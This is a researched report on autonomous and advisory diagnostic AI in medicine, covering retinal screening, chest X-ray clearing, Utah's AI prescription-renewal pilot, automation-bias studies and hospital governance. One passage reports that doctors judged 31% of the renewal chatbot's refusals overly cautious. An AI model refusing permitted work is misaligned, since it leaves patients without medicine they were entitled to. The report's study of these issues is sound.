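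The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. It has also developed LumineticsGo, a version for a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a test of LumineticsGo at eight primary care practices in 2023. Competitors followed, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

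There is some evidence that such tests reach more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. The effect on people's sight also depends on whether those who test positive get treatment.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian developer Oxipit, has had European certification as a class IIb device since 2022. It examines adult chest X-rays for 75 kinds of finding. If it classifies a scan with enough confidence as showing nothing that needs action, it issues a normal report and no radiologist reads the scan. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, every other scan goes to the radiologist's worklist with any suspected findings marked. ChestLink therefore never diagnoses a disease on its own.

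A strict confidence threshold keeps misses rare but leaves most normal scans for radiologists to read. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, according to an Oxipit press release (2022). At those rates, if a department took 1,000 chest X-rays and 600 were normal, ChestLink would clear about 218 normal scans and one abnormal one. Radiologists would still read the other 781.

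A Danish team tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients and estimated that it could remove up to 28% of normal scans from radiologists' work. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said in an RSNA news release quoted by AuntMinnie that the team found no X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake. That is encouraging, but 1,529 patients are too few to rule out rare errors. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be about 1 in 500, or 200 a year at a hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* covers a much larger British evaluation, which compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. This comparison measures agreement with the reports, including any mistakes in them. All three studies used existing X-rays, so none followed patients whose scans no radiologist had read.

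Oxipit introduces autonomous reporting in stages. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes an audit of a hospital's past X-rays to find out what share the software could clear, followed by a period in which radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check its reports. Before certification, the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at pilot sites. Once it works alone, daily summaries list the cases it reported so the hospital can recheck them.

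Vara's mammography software has the same basic design. In both cases the certificate allows the company to sell the product, but a hospital must still follow other laws, such as the British rule on recording a clinical evaluation of each X-ray.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's experiment concerns treatment, not diagnosis, but it is a useful comparison because the state wrote its conditions into a contract. Doctronic offers an AI chatbot that renews existing prescriptions, a task that state law reserves for licensed professionals. The company and the state signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules for these renewals for 12 months, with one possible extension, against the company or against doctors whose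 only role was to be the named prescriber. The agreement did not waive federal law or a patient's right to sue. Federal law also restricts who may prescribe, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The chatbot may renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. Complex or conflicting cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any point. The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

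- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. The best-known American experiment in autonomous prescribing was therefore still advisory. The article also reported that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, far fewer than the agreement requires.

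The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but it does not support moving to the second.

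The early results do not settle the matter either. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, the share that at least one doctor found appropriate rose to 97%. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. If it does, these agreement rates will no longer describe the software in use. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. One reason is that the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong if a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease.

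The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks the laboratory results and clinical notes that matter most in long-term illness. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records, but did not recommend refusing patients who decline. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list and adding checks for blood thinners. Both were on the list even though it was meant to exclude risky drugs, so a narrow task is not necessarily safe.

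Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI system, company officials told Medical Economics (2026). But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company owes, so a patient could have gained little from the policy if a court had upheld those terms. In its May memorandum, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Even without these terms, it is unclear whether the company would be as responsible as a doctor who signs a prescription. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not settled this, mostly because nobody had asked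 them to decide it.

### Which safeguards did regulators require?

The three products share several safeguards, though not always for the same reason.

| Feature | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | One eye disease, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of it | Whether an adult chest X-ray is normal | Whether to renew one of about 190 drugs |
| Refusal of poor inputs | Gives no result if the photographs are too poor | Passes on any scan it cannot confidently call normal | Turns away patients it cannot verify and escalates conflicting information |
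| Route to a clinician | Referral after a positive result; retest or referral after no result | A radiologist reads every scan it does not clear | The software, the patient or the pharmacist can bring in a doctor |
| Prospective evidence | A trial before authorisation | Supervised use before certification, plus studies of existing X-rays | The pilot itself gathers it |
| A party that answers for errors | The maker, by contract | No special arrangement in the certification | An insured company, with the extent of its liability unsettled |

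The only firm requirement in all three cases was that the AI answer a narrow question. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for a specific group of patients, and its rules for retinal software require a warning against other uses. A European certificate covers the purpose the maker has defined. Utah's contract prohibits renewals of any drug not on the list.

Requirements for handling poor inputs vary more. The FDA's rules require training and warnings about image quality, and a plan for managing failures. They do not explicitly require software to reject a bad photograph, although IDx built that feature into its system. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to verify each patient and prescription, but when verification fails, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of a doctor, which could leave them without their medicine.

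The FDA and Utah both required a route to a clinician. For IDx-DR, this is mainly a labelling requirement. The labelling must stress that patients need follow-up care, but nothing in the authorisation ensures that they get it. For ChestLink, the route is part of its certified purpose. These routes mostly help patients whom the software flags or cannot assess. A patient with a false negative from IDx-DR may wait a year for the next test. If ChestLink clears an abnormal X-ray, the patient depends on someone rechecking it or on symptoms that bring them back.

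The FDA's rules require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, which in practice favours a prospective trial but does not require one. EU law requires a clinical evaluation, but a manufacturer can often base it on existing data. Utah let Doctronic begin before it had evidence on prescription renewals, and used doctors' review to limit the risk. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, a different task from renewing prescriptions.

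No regulator in these cases required a named party to pay for every error. The makers of IDx-DR accepted liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Utah made Doctronic responsible for operating its system properly but did not require it to buy insurance. EU device law comes closest by requiring makers to have enough financial cover for their potential product liability, but this does not help a patient who cannot show that the product was defective. The requirement also applies to advisory devices.

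## Does a clinician's review make AI diagnosis safer?

Advisory-only rules rest on the assumption that a clinician who reviews the AI's output will catch its errors without discarding its correct findings. Five radiology societies described this idea in a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and added that recent studies cast doubt on it. Catching errors while keeping correct findings is hard because clinicians tend to accept the software's mistakes when they trust it and reject its good advice when they don't.

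### Fifty bleeds and one radiologist

Suppose a hospital runs AI on 500 head CTs, of which 50 show a bleed. The software flags 45 of the bleeds and misses five. It also wrongly flags 30 of the 450 scans without a bleed. A radiologist then reads every scan with the AI's result on the screen.

If the radiologist searches the unflagged scans as carefully as they would without software, and catches 85% of the five bleeds there, 0.75 bleeds remain undetected on average (5 × 0.15). A radiologist who is reassured by the absence of a flag might catch only 20%, which leaves four. Both radiologists sign every report and comply with an advisory-only rule.

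These figures cover only the bleeds that the AI missed. The radiologist can also miss a bleed that the AI found, by rejecting a correct flag. A radiologist who ignored the software and caught 85% of all bleeds would reject 15% of the correct flags, or 6.75 on average. They would miss 7.5 bleeds in total, more than the five the software would miss alone.

| Who decides | AI misses left undetected | Correct flags rejected | Total bleeds missed | False alarms accepted |
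|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Radiologist who searches carefully and accepts every correct flag | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Radiologist who defers to the AI | 4 | 0 | 4 | 27 |
| Radiologist who ignores the AI | 0.75 | 6.75 | 7.5 | 3 |

The careful radiologist finds 4.25 extra bleeds, but would lose that gain by rejecting more than 9.4% of the 45 correct flags. The deferential radiologist finds one extra bleed, so rejecting one correct flag cancels that gain.

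A radiologist's review can benefit patients even if it finds no extra bleeds, because the radiologist can dismiss false alarms. In the table, the careful radiologist dismisses 27 of the 30 false alarms, which could spare those patients a repeat scan or a pause in their blood-thinning drugs. But radiologists also overrule the AI when they reject a correct flag, often on scans that look like the false alarms.

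The 85% is also optimistic, because it holds only if the bleeds the AI misses are no harder to see than the others. If radiologists also tend to miss small or faint bleeds, they will catch fewer of the bleeds the AI misses, however carefully they look.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

In the best-known experiment on deference, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to decide on follow-up. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

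RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced, a group of only five who averaged more than 15 years in practice.

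The fall is too large to dismiss, but it does not measure what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the system, so they measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital should tolerate. The study also mainly compared right advice with wrong advice, rather than advice with no advice. Advice that is right 38 times out of 50 deserves some weight, and a sensible radiologist who gives it that weight will sometimes make an error as a result. Without the advice, the radiologists might have done worse overall on the 50 mammograms.

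*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did compare the same readers with and without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans twice for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans the AI had wrongly marked a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

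Experience fully protected readers in one experiment but only partly in the other. Both experiments had very few senior readers, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that experience fully protects its consultants.

### Why an accurate AI did not help radiologists on average

Experiments with planted errors show the effect of bad advice. Whether a hospital gains from the review depends on the combined effect of good and bad advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the latest version of work they first released in 2023.

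The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities for various diseases, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. The researchers scored their readings against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

On average, access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' performance, although access to the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Those predictions improved their performance when the AI was highly confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and harmed the performance of those who were confident.

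Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own impression, an error the researchers call automation neglect. This alone would reduce the AI's benefit but could not make its advice harmful. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, even though both came largely from the same image, and this second error caused the harm.

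A radiologist who uses an AI's result can overestimate the probability of disease by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI then gives a positive result that, taken alone, would also multiply the odds by four. If that result reflects only the same shadow, the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence multiplies by four again and gets odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. The patient may then get antibiotics because of this error.

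Automation neglect is compatible with what Dratsch and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will follow too much bad advice and also reject too much good advice. The results may differ partly because of what the readers saw. The mammogram readers got a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while the chest X-ray readers got probabilities.

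Hospitals would benefit from knowing which clinicians use AI well. Yu, Moehring and colleagues tried to predict this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), using data on 140 radiologists from the same project. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's accuracy on the particular case strongly affected radiologists' performance, which worsened when the AI was wrong.

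Other fields show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for advisory-only rules because it suggests that a clinician's review adds least when the software is most accurate. The chest X-ray experiment used an AI from a 2019 paper. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but radiologists could still double-count its evidence.

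Experiments cannot show how behaviour changes after years of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced FDA-authorised software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The share of positive results they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

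The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Agreement rates would look the same either way. Patient deaths did not change, which rules out a disaster but not a modest number of missed clots. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none, so patients in the same hospital system were getting very different kinds of review.

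### Sharing the work in Swedish breast screening

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI to change how radiologists shared the reading of mammograms. In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read each one. In the trial, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and a second read those most likely to show cancer.

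Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results of the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. This is a much better test than agreement with a radiologist, because it depends on what later happened to the women.

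Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 women against 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it succeeded.

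Other results favoured the AI group more clearly. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it did so without more false alarms, since specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In earlier results from the trial, AI support had also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

MASAI shows that radiologists working with AI can match or beat two radiologists with much less reading. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance. For the same reason, it does not justify removing the last reader from low-risk mammograms, as Vara's product does. The trial also had favourable conditions that an emergency department at night mostly lacks: experienced radiologists, a single AI product, and planned screening that left time to think.

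### Doctors who consult a language model

Language models advise on the whole case, including which diseases to consider and what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using either their normal references alone or those references plus GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, which suggests that many of the doctors who had the model made little use of its better answers.

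Later trials had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about managing a patient's care, and those who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system built for collaboration. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 82% or 85% with the system, depending on whether they or the model went first, and 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the teams' scores.

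All these gains depend on the model usually being right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received correct advice throughout. A good model would make errors in far fewer than half of cases, so the trial is better evidence of how well doctors detect errors than of the net effect of using such a model.

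Since then, models have moved further ahead of individual doctors on tests of diagnosis. In April 2026, Science published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records from real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). In one case, the model correctly suggested from the records that lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained a patient's illness. The model worked only from text, so it was not tested on noticing how patients looked or moved.

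### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

Microsoft's study, published in Science on 22 October 2026, tested a harder part of diagnosis, deciding what to find out. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system, MAI-DxO, uses a program called an orchestrator to run a simulated panel of clinical experts. MAI-DxO starts with little information, then chooses questions about the patient's history and examination, orders tests, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as results arrive.

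On the benchmark's 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the benchmark's other part, which used more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version designed to limit spending on tests still scored 81% on the hard cases.

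In an earlier version of the comparison, which Microsoft published in 2025, 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The new study addresses the objection about textbooks, and the gap is still very large. The objection about colleagues remains, because Microsoft compared the AI with individual physicians, not specialist teams. A generalist would normally refer patients like these.

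The simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. A simulated patient answers the question asked and doesn't forget a drug, play down a symptom or become too ill to talk. The case file supplies the examination findings, so nobody has to examine the patient well enough to get them. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would get the right treatment or recover.

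For advisory-only use, the most important gap is that the comparison was between doctors and the AI, and did not include doctors who reviewed the AI's answers. If a generalist reviewed MAI-DxO's answers to 100 of the hard cases, about 17 would be wrong and 83 right. The review would improve accuracy only if the doctor corrected more errors than they introduced. A doctor who would solve 36 of the cases alone is at a disadvantage, but that score is not enough to predict how well they would review the answers, because spotting an implausible diagnosis is often easier than working out the right one.

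Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will test how the AI handles people who give incomplete answers, but not whether physicians make better decisions after seeing its assessment.

### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

A clinician can catch the AI's mistakes only if they can still diagnose without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported that doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland may have lost some of that ability after they began using AI that highlights polyps on the video. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

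The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

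If radiologists' detection of unflagged bleeds fell by the same proportion, the careful reader would catch 67% of them instead of 85%. Of the five bleeds the AI missed, the reader would also miss an average of 1.65, up from 0.75. Nobody has shown that the colonoscopy result applies to radiology, but even a smaller decline would weaken the check that advisory-only rules depend on.

The study was observational, which leaves other explanations open. Venet Osmani, one of the independent experts quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the period before AI to 1,382 in the period after, so a heavier workload could have lowered detection. The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was also only 25.3%, lower than the rate before its introduction. The software is meant to help doctors find polyps, so the later patients or working conditions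 may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture.

But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that long-term use of such software can teach doctors instead of eroding their skill. Both effects are plausible, since a doctor may learn from studying each highlighted polyp or may stop searching and wait for the highlight. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it does not yet prove that AI caused the decline.

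### Would reading the scan first help?

The obvious remedy for deference to the AI is to have clinicians record their own opinion before seeing its output. If the software then marks a bleed they missed, they can look at the scan again.

The evidence that clinicians are more accurate when they assess a case before seeing the AI's output is weak. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's predictions only after assessing the same cases without them. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of order on diagnostic quality. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the model did, a difference that could be due to chance. Going first keeps the AI from influencing a clinician's initial opinion, but the clinician can still wrongly abandon that opinion after seeing the AI's output.

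In a 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed the BI-RADS category they had assigned because the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without seeing anything new.

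Having clinicians read a scan before they see the AI's result is still useful if the system stores their first opinion. The hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they did the reverse. An investigator can also see what the radiologist thought before seeing that result. These are good reasons for a hospital to set the reading order by policy. Mock jurors have also judged radiologists more leniently when the radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. However, reading first adds time to every scan and loses any time the AI might have saved. The reading order also makes no difference to an emergency scan until someone opens it.

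In RSNA's account of the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested other safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The first two have a mixed record. Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still combined them badly with their own impressions, and twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. Training aimed at the specific errors clinicians make could work better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist assisted by AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's probabilities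 with their own impressions.

Until then, their calculations support dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction, and rarely the radiologist with the AI's advice. An advisory-only rule prevents a hospital from giving cases to the AI alone, but the hospital could still hide the AI's prediction when the software is uncertain, which is when the advice made radiologists perform worse. The clinician would still make every decision, but the developer would have to support this use, and someone would have to check that the hidden predictions would not have caught serious disease.

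## Why do hospital boards restrict AI to advice?

Hospitals often restrict AI more tightly than the law does. Few laws require a clinician to make every diagnosis, but *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026) sets a general rule for Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, an NHS trust in northern England: "AI outcomes or outputs must be reviewed by a human." Evidence on whether such review improves diagnosis is mixed. A board may still want the rule because the hospital has to answer for mistakes, often without knowing much about the software it has bought.

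### Answering for software the hospital did not build

In most US states, health care providers remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). A hospital's contract with the developer may also prevent it from recovering its costs. A clinician's review gives the hospital a chance to catch an error before it reaches the patient, and it means that somebody can explain the decision afterwards.

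The hospital also has a self-interested reason, because the review puts responsibility on the clinician. Law360 reported that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards leaves responsibility with doctors even when their employer supplies the AI. The California Hospital Association likewise states in an issue brief that "clinicians retain full responsibility for patient care".

Hospital staff usually cannot inspect the model. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that doctors also have limited ability to judge which products are reliable (*Diagnostic AI tops ECRI's annual patient safety list*, 2026).

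A hospital can also require human review before it has worked out the rest of its AI policy. James Paget University Hospitals, another NHS trust, said in an undated reply to a freedom of information request that it was piloting AI while still developing its policies.

### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients?

A model trained on one set of patients may work less well in a different setting, MedTech Dive noted in its report on a study of US hospitals. The study used responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey, and about 65% of them used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals that used the models, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had checked for bias, Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reported.

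In the 2024 survey, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their predictive AI models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. ASTP/ONC, the US government office for health information technology, reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, but these headline figures include hospitals that tested only some of their models. Comparing the headline figures therefore makes the progress look much larger than it was.

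These figures may be too favourable. Another 15% did not know whether they had evaluated accuracy. Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024, and they described their own practice. The survey covered models linked to the electronic health record, including those for billing and scheduling, so it does not show how many hospitals test software that reads scans.

Small hospitals would struggle to test such software well. Suppose a hospital runs a bleed detector on 500 old head CTs, of which 50 show a bleed, and the software finds 45. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the software misses one bleed in five or one in 25. Keeping a radiologist on every scan is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but it does not replace testing, because a radiologist who sees one scan at a time is unlikely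 to notice the software getting slightly worse over a year.

### The dispute over AI agents

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, make it harder to decide who should answer for a mistake. Brian Anderson described a "standoff" in October 2026 between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". He said hospitals were deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks. They feared an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Clinicians may also be unable to tell why an agent made a decision.

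The American Medical Association wants to hold accountable whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. An AI laboratory would then be accountable for a hidden fault in its model, and a hospital for giving the agent unnecessary access. Brian Anderson expects technology companies to accept some shared liability, and cites the malpractice insurance that Doctronic bought for its prescription chatbot. Tanner's article quotes no AI laboratory, so it presents only one side of the dispute. Until the two sides agree, a hospital can avoid much of the problem by letting an agent prepare orders but not send them.

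### What the accreditation guidance requires

On 17 September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Hooper Lundy points out in *Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Release Governance Frameworks* (2025).

Under the guidance, a hospital should have written AI policies, put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep its board informed about uses, outcomes and possible harm. Before buying a tool, it should find out how the developer tested it and whether the developer will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After installation, it should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. It should also report safety events confidentially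 to an independent organisation. The guidance also covers privacy, data security, bias and training.

None of the seven elements requires a clinician to review each result. They do include monitoring, but monitoring costs money. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, describes it as unclear who should validate the models and who should pay.

In May 2026, CHAI followed the guidance with eight "playbooks" that cover a tool's life from vetting to decommissioning (HIT Consultant, 2026). A week later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was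 the first to earn the certification.

The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and does not assess individual products or whether a particular use is appropriate. A certified hospital could still have a poor bleed detector, though it should be more likely than an uncertified one to notice the problem.

### Why ECRI ranked diagnostic AI first

ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, put "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" at the top of its list of patient safety concerns for 2026. According to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026), experts from ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices judged each proposed topic on how severe, frequent and widespread the harm could be, how hard it was to recognise or address, and how much pressure it would put on an organisation. The ranking is therefore a judgement about risk, and does not mean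 that diagnostic AI injured more patients than the staff shortages or crowded emergency departments lower on the list.

ECRI's reasons include biased training data, undisclosed testing methods and clinicians' loss of skill. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026), ECRI also warns that AI systems often learn to answer every question, even in situations unlike their training data, and that users may not realise when an answer is wrong.

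The most striking figure in the coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. In its summary of ECRI's report, Medical Economics stated that AI "models missed 66% of critical conditions", although the publication also explained that researchers had made up the cases. The figure comes from *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital, not models that diagnose. The researchers trained these models on public research data and did not test products on sale.

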